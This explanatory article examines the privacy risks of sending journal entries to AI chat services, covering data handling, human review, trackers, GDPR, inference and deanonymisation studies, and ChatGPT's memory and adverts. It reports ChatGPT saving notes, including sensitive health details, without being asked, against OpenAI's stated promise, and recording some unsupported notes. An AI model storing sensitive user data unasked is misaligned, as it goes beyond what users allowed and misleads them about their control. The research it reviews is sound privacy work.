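# Privacy risks of sending private thoughts and journals to AI services

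## What happens to a private entry sent to an AI service

People use AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through a website or phone app, but the language model that writes the replies runs on computers that the provider controls. The provider is the company that runs the service (OpenAI for ChatGPT, Google for Gemini and Anthropic for Claude). Some of what people type is private writing, such as journal entries. Once they send it, the provider has a copy, and how private the writing remains depends on what the provider does with that copy and who else can get access to it.

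Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots as mental health support, described telling chatbots things they would not tell another person, because it felt private and free of judgment. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) say people also confide in chatbots because of the cost and stigma of therapy and the shortage of therapists. They cite earlier research in which people disclosed more when replies were human-like and sympathetic, even if they were careful about privacy. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought of ChatGPT as a personal digital journal but later decided it was closer to "a journal you share with a company holding millions of other journals".

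Suppose, then, that someone types this invented entry into ChatGPT on a phone:

> Dana told me she's leaving Mark and made me swear not to tell anyone. Had a panic attack on the tram home, the second this month. Why do other people's problems do this to me?

### From the phone to the model

Before the entry leaves the phone, the app encrypts it: it scrambles the text with a key that the phone and the provider's server have just agreed on. Whoever runs the café wifi can see that the phone is exchanging data with OpenAI, and roughly how much, but cannot read the words. This is encryption in transit, and it ends at the provider's server. The server has the key and turns the entry back into readable text, because the model needs the actual words to compute a reply. Some messaging apps encrypt a message all the way from one user's phone to another's, so that the company in the middle carries text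 it cannot read. With a chatbot the company is not in the middle. Its server is the other end of the conversation. (A few services run the model on hardware meant to hide the text even from the operator, but that is not the usual arrangement.)

An entry may also reach more than one company. In *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, the security researcher Olejnik warns that some smaller platforms pass prompts through several services, and that users cannot clearly see where their text goes.

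Along with the entry, OpenAI collects the device's IP address, type and identifiers, and the time of the request, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). The account also holds the writer's name, contact details and date of birth. This makes the writer easy to identify even though the entry is unsigned.

The server then combines the entry with the provider's standing instructions, the earlier messages in the chat and any facts the service has stored about the user, and sends all of it to the model. Generating the reply does not change the model, but a record of the exchange remains in the provider's databases.

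An AI service's website can also send some of this to outside companies. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbot sites, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and recorded everything the browser sent. Seventeen sites shared information with at least one third party. Fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifier, which contains none of its words but lets the recipient link other data to the same chat. Three sites (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent the prompt and parts of the reply, in readable form, to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors see and do on a page so that the site's owner can replay it. Clarity also received the account holder's name and email address, because they were on the page.

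The team found that ChatGPT shared a conversation identifier with third parties, but no words from the prompt. Seven of the services offered private modes, and in those the team saw neither content nor identity reach any third party. The team tested one short prompt per site in Chrome and did not test phone apps. Browser traffic also can't show what a provider passes on from its own servers. Still, the finding about Clarity comes from working products, and all three companies' privacy policies named other recipients but not Clarity.

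### Storage, checks and human readers

The exchange is saved in the user's chat history. OpenAI stores this content on its own systems and those of its contractors, in the United States and elsewhere.

Software at the AI service examines the entry. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes scanning users' content with several tools, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and reasoning models. When these flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police, and it may alert a parent when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) also describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious danger that the company keeps for a limited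 time and separately from ordinary memory. The entry about a panic attack on a tram would probably not trigger a staff review, an alert or a safety summary, as it mentions no wish to hurt anyone, but the software has to process the entry to establish that.

An essay on the blog emptysqua.re discusses whether it matters if only a machine reads private information. It borrows an example from the philosophers Eldon Soifer and David Elliott, in which someone in the shower notices a watcher at the window and cares a good deal whether it is the neighbour or the neighbour's cat. The author compares advertising networks to the cat but finds language models harder to place, because they can infer things a person never revealed, and those inferences then stay on file until an official decides to read them. The author is writing about government surveillance, but the point about files also applies to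 a stored diary, whatever one thinks about being "seen" by software.

People read some conversations. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may open a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), reviewers rate a subset of chats and suggest better answers, and Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. Anthropic describes a similar step, along with tools that filter or obscure sensitive details, in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Detaching the account helps the writer more than it helps Dana. Unless a filter catches them, her name and secret are still in the text, and a reviewer who knew her could recognise the story.

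If the memory setting is on, the service may store facts from the entry and use them in later conversations. If the training setting is on, the provider may use the conversation to train future models.

The training switch governs only one use of the text, though many users seem likely to read it as a general privacy switch. With training off, an ordinary chat stays in the history, safety software still scans it, and staff can still open it to investigate abuse or answer a legal demand. Even a temporary chat leaves a copy for up to 30 days at OpenAI and 72 hours at Google. A user can also unknowingly override this choice by giving feedback. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company uses content to improve its models if training is on or if the user gives feedback. Google collects the last 24 hours of chats along with any feedback. Anthropic may use conversations that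 its safety software flags to improve its internal safety models. Olejnik adds that outsiders can hardly verify a promise not to train.

Deleting the entry removes it from the visible history immediately and, in most cases, from the provider's systems some weeks later. Providers may keep it longer for security or to meet legal duties, and may also keep copies they have already separated from the account.

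### Who could obtain the entry

Each possible reader would need something different.

| Reader | What that reader would need |
|---|---|
| The provider | Nothing more; its server receives readable text |
| Staff and contractors | A reason the provider accepts, or a willingness to abuse their access |
| Advertisers and analytics firms | A tracker that captures page text, or a provider that shares it |
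| An employer | Administrator rights over a work account |
| Police, courts and opponents in a lawsuit | A legal order, or a provider that volunteers the text |
| A buyer of the company | A sale, merger or bankruptcy that includes user data |
| Thieves | The user's password or unlocked phone, or a way into the systems of the provider or a contractor |
| The public | A link that the user shared, or a database that someone left open |

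Some of these conditions are easier to meet than they look. OpenAI's US policy lets it give personal data to authorities or other third parties when the law requires it, and also when the company decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. Prospective buyers may see personal data while examining the business, before any sale. Chatbot conversations also lack the legal confidentiality that covers what a patient tells a therapist, as *Engagement-Optimized Care* notes, so a court can demand them.

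OpenAI states that it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. However, a provider can choose which adverts to show without giving advertisers any text, and OpenAI's US policy provides for personalised adverts on its Free and Go plans. Google stated in May 2026 that it was not using Gemini chats to show adverts, and promised to tell users if that changed.

### What the entry states and what it gives away

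Any of these readers could learn more from the entry than it states. Wang and colleagues distinguish disclosure, which is what a person communicates, from exposure, which is what a system can recover from it. The diarist discloses a panic attack and a friend's plan to leave her husband. A reader could also guess that the diarist lives in a city with trams and may have an anxiety disorder. Working out such unstated facts about a person is called attribute inference. Guesses from three sentences are weak, but a year of entries gives many more clues. Someone who collects the stated and inferred facts about one person and keeps them for later use has a profile of that person.

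Long before language models, people could infer private facts by combining details that revealed little on their own. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) retells an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions at a party that the first person whose confession he heard admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and says he was the first person to confess to him. Neither remark alone reveals that the guest is a murderer, but anyone who hears both can infer it. Diaries often contain details that can be combined in this way. If a writer names Dana in one entry and calls her the deputy head at their school in another, a stranger who reads both can find her.

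OpenAI states in its US policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, though it does use personal data to estimate their age. This commitment would not bind a thief who obtained a user's entry.

### The friend who never agreed

European law covers Dana as well as the writer. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, protects personal data. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, uses the regulation's definition of personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable if others can single them out directly or indirectly, so a first name and a few circumstances can be enough.

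The GDPR gives stronger protection to special-category data. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists data about a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and trade union membership. It also lists genetic data and biometrics, such as fingerprints, used to identify someone. Nobody may process such data unless an exception applies, for example the person's explicit consent. *Data concerning health*, a glossary entry from ERA, the EU's railway agency, defines health data to include mental health, so the panic attack is covered. The end of a marriage is not on the list as such, so the detail Dana most wants hidden probably gets the weaker protection.

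The GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal purposes, so the diarist breaks no data protection rule by writing about a friend. The provider has no such exemption. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that records without names attached would count as personal only for a holder who could identify the person. A contractor reviewing the entry without the account details might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. The EU's member states dropped the change in a February 2026 draft, IAPP reported, and the compromise text of May dropped it too. The wider reform was still before the Council in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

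Contextual integrity, the theory set out in Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), comes closer than the legal categories to capturing what Dana would object to. It holds that privacy is the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy, and that a flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Describing a flow requires specifying the sender, recipient, subject, type of information and "transmission principle", the condition under which the information passes. Dana told a friend about her own marriage, in confidence. The friend then sent the same information to a company under that company's terms of service. The subject and type of information are unchanged, but the sender, recipient and condition are new. Nissenbaum uses a friend who reveals the details of a troubled marriage as an example of a broken norm.

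Under contextual integrity, the new flow could still be justified if it serves the interests and values at stake well enough. People have long written their friends' secrets in diaries and told them to therapists, and few would call either a betrayal. The judgment depends largely on whether an AI service is more like a diary or therapist, or more like an acquaintance who keeps notes. Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that this freedom to choose the comparison would make the theory dangerous as a legal standard, since a company with good lawyers would usually get the comparison it wanted. That seems a fair worry about courts, but a weaker objection to using the theory to identify what changed when the writer sent the entry.

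Survey participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cared most about being asked before their chat data was used and having their personal information removed from it. Nobody asked Dana or removed her information. Google acknowledges that it processes personal data users supply about other people, and it asks users to respect those people's rights. Under the GDPR, Dana could ask a provider what data it holds about her or ask it to delete that data, but she would first have to know that the entry exists.

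## An experiment in recovering a person's profile from one conversation

To measure what a reader could recover from private writing, a researcher needs both the writing and the true facts about its author. Diaries rarely come with those facts, and collecting them from real people in distress would create a new privacy risk, so Wang and colleagues simulated people instead.

They adapted their inference method from Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), whose *Beyond Memorization* was the first comprehensive study of attribute inference by language models. That team collected public comments by 520 Reddit users and had nine models guess eight facts about each user, such as age, income and place of birth. In one of the paper's examples, someone complains about "waiting for a hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. The best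 results were about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers.

The researchers, however, wrote the "correct" answers themselves after reading the same comments. They could label 1,184 facts, a little over two of the possible eight per person. The 85% therefore measures how often a model found what a careful human reader could also find. Nobody knew the true age or income of most of these users, so the study could not show how much of a person's full profile a model can recover.

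### Simulated people with known answers

Wang and colleagues began with the profiles to be recovered, drawing 240 from the National Health Interview Survey, a US government survey. They chose 80 people each with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. Each profile had 21 attributes. Nine covered health and treatment, such as medication and how often the person felt depressed, and twelve were facts such as age, occupation and marital status.

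For each profile, the team had one language model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) play the person and another (OpenAI's GPT-5.4) play a supportive chatbot. Only the first model had the profile. The team instructed it to write briefly and casually, to "treat your personal information as private by default", and to deflect anything that felt too sensitive. A licensed psychotherapist on the team reviewed these instructions. Each simulated user sent about 12 messages. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript, without the profile, and ranked up to three guesses for each attribute.

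### What the percentages count

The paper reports that one conversation exposes 33–41% of a profile. It also reports accuracy of 76.5% on the first guess and 94.3% within three. Both pairs of figures describe the same guesses. The second pair looks so much higher because it leaves out every attribute on which the model ventured no guess, and that was more than half of them. For an average simulated person, the 21 attributes divide like this:

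| Outcome | Attributes out of 21 |
|---|---|
| No guess | 12.0 |
| First guess right | 6.9 |
| Second or third guess right | 1.6 |
| All guesses wrong | 0.5 |

A reader who trusted the model's first guess would get about seven attributes right, which is the 33% figure. The 41% figure also includes attributes where the right answer came second or third, bringing the total to eight or nine. This count is generous, because someone with a list of three possible occupations does not know which is right. In the worst case, the model got 11 attributes right on the first guess and 15 within three guesses. These attributes described a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree and a child at home, who treated patients in a hospital, had anxiety and depression, and had seen a counsellor in the past year.

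The seven facts include some that the simulated users stated outright. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as disclosed whenever the inference model found enough evidence to guess at it, so their figures do not separate stated facts from inferred ones. They note that age, sex and marital status tended to be explicit when they came up at all. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much a conversation contains than of how well a model can infer what users leave unsaid.

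In the paper, 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes. This count is generous because it accepts a correct answer in any of three guesses, and one attribute, the distress level, has only three possible values, so three different guesses are certain to include the right one. A correct "no" also counts as exposure, such as the fact in the worst-case profile that the woman was not currently in counselling. The finding mostly holds on first guesses alone, with the model correctly identifying the person's current or past mental health conditions in about 222 conversations. This is unsurprising, since every conversation was about someone's mental health.

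### Easy guesses

A high score can also come from knowing what most people are like. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) discusses the usual remedy, which is to compare the score with a baseline that someone could achieve using only general statistics. In work on the US census, for example, one baseline assigned each person the majority race or ethnicity of their neighbourhood. An inference counts as a leak only to the extent that it is more accurate than such guesses.

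Wang and colleagues report no baseline, but their figures allow some rough ones. Because they sampled the three distress levels equally, always guessing the same level would be right about a third of the time. The model's first guess was right 65% of the time, clearly better than chance. It also scored 65% on occupation, which has so many possible answers that a blind guess would rarely be right. On sexual orientation, it was right in 93% of the 43 conversations where it guessed, but most American adults are straight, so always answering "straight" would do nearly as well.

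### Simulated distress and real distress

The team compared the simulated conversations with HOPE, a collection of transcripts from real counselling sessions. The inference model found evidence of a similar number of attributes in each conversation, on average 9.03 in the simulated ones and 9.11 in the real ones, but they were often different attributes. It inferred the severity of depression in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones. It inferred the client's sex in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones, and age in 47% and 88%. Real people reveal their age and sex through passing remarks about work or family, which are less common when a model simulates a distressed patient and focuses on symptoms.

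For a real person, then, the recovered facts would probably be more about age, sex and education and less about the severity of an illness. It is unknown whether there would still be seven of them, because the HOPE transcripts don't include true profiles to check the guesses against. The transcripts are also of sessions with human counsellors, and people may well talk differently to a chatbot.

The simulation could have raised or lowered the success rate. The instruction to keep things private presumably lowered it. But a model that has just read a profile may write like a stereotype of a depressed hospital worker, and a second model trained on much the same text may infer the profile from those hints more easily than from a real person's. The experiment shows that this recovery is possible, but its percentages are not reliable estimates for ChatGPT's users.

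### Real chat histories

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested real users and included a baseline. They paid 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories and state their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and had Llama 3.3, a model from Meta that anyone can download, guess from the rest. The paper's results for each group work out to these shares of users:

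| Fact | Model right | Always guessing the commonest answer | Median share of history needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% | 5% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% | 5% |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% | 70% |

(The last column covers users for whom the model settled on the right answer, and 5% was the smallest portion tested.)

The model beat the baseline on all three facts, but by a wide margin only on country. Country may also have been easier to infer than it seems. Most of the Brazilians revealed theirs by writing in Portuguese, and city names may have stayed in the text, because the paper describes searching for place names only to count disclosures.

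For 212 of the Indian users, the pair also tested more sensitive facts. On religion, the model scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and answering "Hindu" for everyone in a group with that mix would also score 0.71.

The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It also mistook many Pakistani users with fluent English or technical skills for Americans or Britons. For these people, someone acting on a false profile is a greater danger than a stranger learning the truth.

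### What a long journal adds

Wang and colleagues looked at single conversations and found that length accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how many attributes the model guessed at. A journal, by contrast, covers the same person day after day, which could reveal habits and temperament as well as facts.

*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test on real diaries. For about two weeks, 108 adults recorded a one-minute account of the most significant event of each day. Each person produced roughly 15 entries and 1,800 words, which a keen diarist might write in a weekend. Six commercial models scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychological difficulty, including negative affectivity (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), detachment and poor impulse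 control. The researchers averaged the scores and compared them with the participants' daily questionnaires about themselves.

The average correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Earlier research found about the same agreement (0.43 to 0.45) between people's ratings of themselves and other people's ratings of them. This is far from a diagnosis, as it leaves more than four-fifths of the variation between people unexplained. The models were worse at tracking one person's changes from day to day (0.28). They did best on negative affectivity, with a correlation of 0.54 with ratings from clinical interviews. For antagonism, meaning hostile or callous behaviour, neither the models' scores nor the participants' own ratings matched the interviews. The researchers suggest that people seldom mention such behaviour unprompted when they talk about their day.

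Models also seem able to infer personality. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven models score the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, from daily video diaries and from people saying whatever came to mind. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as ratings by other people usually do. The University of Michigan's announcement of the study, *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, suggests that AI may understand people "maybe even better than your close family and friends". That is fair only in the narrow sense that relatives' ratings don't match people's self-ratings very closely. Zhu (2025), which tested four models on 555 interviews, is more sceptical and describes inferring personality from natural conversation as "challenging". The findings may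 differ because diary prompts invite people to say how they behaved and felt, or because Zhu compared the models' scores with a questionnaire of only ten items.

More text also makes a writer easier to find. Re-identification means linking anonymous text to its writer. It used to require a patient investigator or data already arranged in tables. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated it for ordinary prose. In their main method, a language model first extracts identifying details from the text, such as jobs, places and interests. A search then finds the most similar profiles in a large collection, and a stronger model compares the best candidates and picks one or none.

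In one experiment, researchers treated each of 9,781 Reddit users as two people, one who posted in the site's main film forum and one who posted in smaller film forums, and tried to match the halves using only the films they discussed. They had the system guess only above a confidence threshold at which nine in ten guesses would be right. It matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

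Anthropic had published transcripts of interviews with scientists about their use of AI, with some details removed. Lermen and colleagues also gave 33 of these transcripts to an AI agent that could search the web. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify them. In similar tests on online profiles, a search cost between $1 and $4 per person.

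Scientists are easy to identify because they publish papers that a search engine can find. The team's highest success rates came from people who had publicly linked their own accounts and probably cared less than most about staying anonymous. None of the experiments used a private diary, which may not match anything public. But diaries mention employers, schools, trips and friends, and a year of entries would contain many such details. The provider already has the account name, so the risk comes from people who get the text without it, such as a contractor who reviews chats or someone who downloads a leaked file.

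### Which inferences people mind

People do not necessarily object to a machine drawing conclusions about them. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and displays inferences from it, along with the messages behind each one. Eighteen regular users rated about a dozen inferences each, 215 in total. The users chose half of these because they stood out to them, and the tool selected the other half because they were sensitive.

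On average, the participants were comfortable (4.0 out of 5) and more curious than upset. One said it was "almost like a journal". But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. Participants often didn't object to the content of these inferences but were disturbed that anyone could have worked it out from their chats.

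Errors also bothered them. Of the 215 inferences, 22 were inaccurate and uncomfortable, while 15 were accurate and uncomfortable. Some errors occurred because the tool treated pasted material as a description of the user. In one case, it mistook a detail in a job advert for a fact about the applicant. A diary that often describes other people's troubles would create many chances for the same mistake. If a provider stores its inferences, as ChatGPT's memory can, such a mistake could affect conversations long afterwards.

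Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and why. It averaged 3.75 when the AI platform used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose adverts, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the user's behalf. Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with advertisers or outside tools. Because the question changed the recipient and the purpose together, some of the gap may reflect a dislike of adverts rather than of advertisers. The group was also small, young and used to AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' tool rather than from any system OpenAI is known to run.

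Participants were most protective of inferences about their relationships, the kind the diary entry about Dana would produce. Their comfort with these inferences averaged 3.11 for the platform and 2.09 for advertisers.

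## ChatGPT's memory and its use in advertising

ChatGPT's memory feature keeps its own notes about users, separate from the inferences that Monteiro and colleagues produced with a research tool and showed to ChatGPT users. Since February 2026, OpenAI has run adverts on its Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. In much of the world, it can use the memory feature's notes to choose which adverts to show.

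### From saved notes to "dreaming"

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes called saved memories. ChatGPT could add a note during a conversation if the user asked or if a detail seemed likely to be useful again. The service supplied the list to the model in later chats, and users could read it and delete items. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new system, compares the old one to a person who jotted down a few things and forgot the rest. The notes also went out of date, so ChatGPT might recommend restaurants in Singapore long after the user had flown home.

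"Dreaming" is OpenAI's name for a background process that reviews a user's past chats to determine what ChatGPT should know. Starting in April 2025, a first version ran alongside the saved notes, and the new memory system uses a much more capable version. Dreaming also updates its notes as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

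ChatGPT wrote each saved note during one conversation, whereas dreaming can combine details from many. If one diary entry mentions a panic attack on the tram, another a week off work and a third a new prescription, dreaming could infer an illness that none of the entries describes.

OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful facts forward, stays current as time passes and follows the user's preferences, including instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again". Following such instructions can help users who notice an unwanted memory, but OpenAI's criteria don't cover whether the system leaves out things that people never wanted it to keep.

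Users can also now check less of what ChatGPT stores. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, they see a summary of highlights that may omit details, though some can switch back to the old list. Depending on the plan and region, memory can draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

Removing a fact from ChatGPT's memory takes several steps. The user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any other chat, file or connected app that contains it. Deleting only the chat may leave the saved memory in place. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to raise a subject but deletes nothing. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT can make new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Writing the entry in a temporary chat is easier, because a temporary chat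 creates no memories unless the user later saves it as a regular chat.

### Who chose what to save

Two research teams have examined what ChatGPT saved about real people, using chat histories that users had exported and donated. Each saved note appears in these histories as a message to an internal tool called "bio".

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under the GDPR. Sixty-five of them had saved notes, 2,050 in total and about 32 each on average. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 7,051 notes from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. These users were among 1,057 donors, apparently the same people whose age, gender and country Zaman and Garimella tried to infer.

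Few users seem to have asked for the notes. Dash and colleagues searched the message just before each note for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found a request before only 84 notes, about 4%. They attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT.

A keyword search would miss a request like "from now on, assume I'm vegan", and it might count "I can't remember when I last slept" as one. The trigger words the paper lists are also all English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Zaman and Hoque searched for Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases as well, and allowed for misspellings, but still found a request behind only 4.64% of notes. The true share could be somewhat higher, but the conclusion would hold unless the searches missed a great many requests.

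Saving notes unasked did not break OpenAI's rules, since OpenAI told users on a help page at the time that ChatGPT might keep useful details "without you needing to ask". Zaman and Hoque object that OpenAI also assured users on the same page that they controlled what ChatGPT remembered. According to another OpenAI help page, *Your year with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT tells users when it saves a note, but when Zaman and Hoque tried this, the notification did not always appear.

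### What the notes contained

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the contents of each note, and found personal data in 28% of the notes and special-category data in 7%. The first figure is probably too low as a legal measure, because the labels were based only on each note's wording. Every note is stored in the account of a user whose name OpenAI has, so even a note about someone's taste in music is probably personal data under the GDPR's broad definition.

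The automated labels for personal and special-category data were not very reliable. On a sample of 100 notes, they matched the human annotators' labels 74% of the time on average, while the annotators matched each other 88% of the time. For comparison, if 28% of notes contained personal data, answering "no" for every note would be right about 72% of the time. The figures for individual users are more useful to a diarist, though they rest on the same labels. They show that 54% of participants had at least one note with special-category data, and 35% had one about their health.

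GPT-4o also found "psychological" content in 52% of the notes. It agreed with the human annotators on this category 93% of the time, but the category is broad. Nearly three-quarters of these notes recorded a desire, which in the paper's scheme includes any preference or goal. Only 14% recorded an emotion, or about 7% of all the notes. Some of those are quite intimate, such as one that reads, in part, "User has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family".

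The paper reports that 84% of the notes were grounded in what the user had said, but this seems to overstate what the team measured. The 84% is the average share of a note's words that also appear in the conversation or in earlier notes about the same user, so a false note could still score high. If someone asks for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saves "User likes Nirvana", most of the words may match even though the person never claimed to like Nirvana.

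In the paper's second test, GPT-4o compared each note with the user's history and classified 77% of notes as repeating or paraphrasing it, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access. At 32 notes per user, that is about three doubtful notes each. One recorded the new occupation of a person whose job the user had asked ChatGPT to make "more interesting". That person seems to be a character in a story.

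Dash and colleagues also propose a defence, a tool called Attribution Shield that rewrites prompts so that they reveal less about the sender.

### Whether passing symptoms became lasting traits

Zaman and Hoque used Llama 3.3 to classify 179,057 conversations and reported that 21.31% contained personal health information (21.13% by the paper's detailed counts). This category included diet and exercise, as well as a user's age, sex or job when it gave background to a health question. About two-thirds of the health conversations were classed as low-risk, with no active illness.

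The researchers also told Llama to assume that a symptom or drug belonged to the user unless the user explicitly said otherwise. Someone who wrote about a friend's medication could therefore be labelled as ill. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the labels and accepted 94% of them. But they could see the model's answers and reasons, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the conversations independently.

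The paper classifies 41% of the notes themselves as health-related. This is hard to reconcile with its risk scores, which put 82% of the notes in the "no risk" class, for text with no personal health data. Many of the 41% probably mention only an age or a job.

The paper's main warning is that memory turned temporary symptoms into permanent traits and kept the riskiest details disproportionately. Its figures do not support the second part. This is how the health information divided up, leaving out two small categories:

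| Kind of health information | Conversations | Saved notes |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex or job given as background | 40% | 62% |
| Diet, exercise and sleep | 25% | 17% |
| Symptoms | 16% | 4% |
| Named clinics, hospitals or doctors | 9% | 6% |
| Stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness | 8% | 5% |

Symptoms and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller share of the notes than of the conversations. The model rated about 3.6% of both the notes and the conversations as high or extreme risk. ChatGPT seems to have filtered out some sensitive material, but far from all of it.

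The claim about symptoms rests on examples, and the paper does not measure how often ChatGPT turned a passing complaint into a lasting description. In one example, ChatGPT responded to a question about a cough by saving a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". In another, it recorded that someone was having treatment for opioid addiction. The researchers had a model replace identifying details before publishing the examples. A cough usually ends within a few weeks, so a note without an end date could mislead ChatGPT long afterwards. Treatment for addiction can last for years, so that note may have been accurate for a long time.

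Dreaming might reduce this problem, since it can revise old notes, but it might also connect health details that were previously in separate chats. Neither audit can settle this because both predate the new system. Zaman and Hoque's donors handed over their histories in February 2026, and Dash and colleagues published that same month. Both teams also counted only saved notes, so they did not capture what the first version of dreaming had inferred in the background. Repeating the audits would be difficult because, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the data that users can export no longer includes memory entries.

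### OpenAI's promise about sensitive details

When OpenAI introduced memory, it wrote in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it was steering ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Its memory help page still included a similar promise when Dash and colleagues consulted it in January 2026.

If the study's labels are roughly right, ChatGPT must have saved some sensitive notes without being asked, despite the training OpenAI had described. Seven per cent of the 2,050 notes, or about 144, contained special-category data, but the team detected only 84 requests to remember anything. Even if every request had been about a sensitive fact, about 60 sensitive notes would have had no request behind them. The real number is probably higher, since people also ask ChatGPT to remember ordinary things. However,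 OpenAI had described how it trained the model but had not guaranteed the result.

By October 2026, the promise was missing from OpenAI's memory page, which instead warned that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT". OpenAI's page on the year with ChatGPT still carried the older wording in September. It is safer to go by the newer warning.

### How ChatGPT chooses an advert

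OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since expanded them to more than 40 countries, according to its *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*. Labelled adverts appear below ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI says the adverts run on separate systems from the model and do not affect its answers.

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, when selecting an advert, the software compares the subject of the current chat and what the user seems to want with the advert's text, the web page it links to, and the advertiser's hints about where it would fit. If several adverts are eligible, their relevance and the advertisers' bids help determine which comes first.

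Press accounts have disagreed about whether past chats and memories also play a part. They do if the user's settings and location allow it. The settings contain a switch for personalised adverts and another for "Past chats and memory". With both on, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats in selecting an advert. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the launch announcement, also lists past chats and memory among the things that shape adverts. The rules differ in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway:

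| Information used to choose adverts | Personalisation on | Personalisation off | EEA and Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General location | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adverts the user hid or clicked | Yes | No | No |
| Past chats and memory | Yes, unless the second switch is off | No | No |

OpenAI's help page does not specify whether the switches are on by default. It includes an illustration with both switches on and a statement that users can "turn off" personalisation at any time. Intelligibberish's blog post *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026) states that personalisation is on by default, which is probably correct outside Europe.

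Users can avoid adverts by paying for a more expensive plan. Free users can also choose an ad-free version with fewer messages and without some tools, such as image generation. OpenAI does not show adverts in temporary chats or on accounts that it believes belong to someone under 18.

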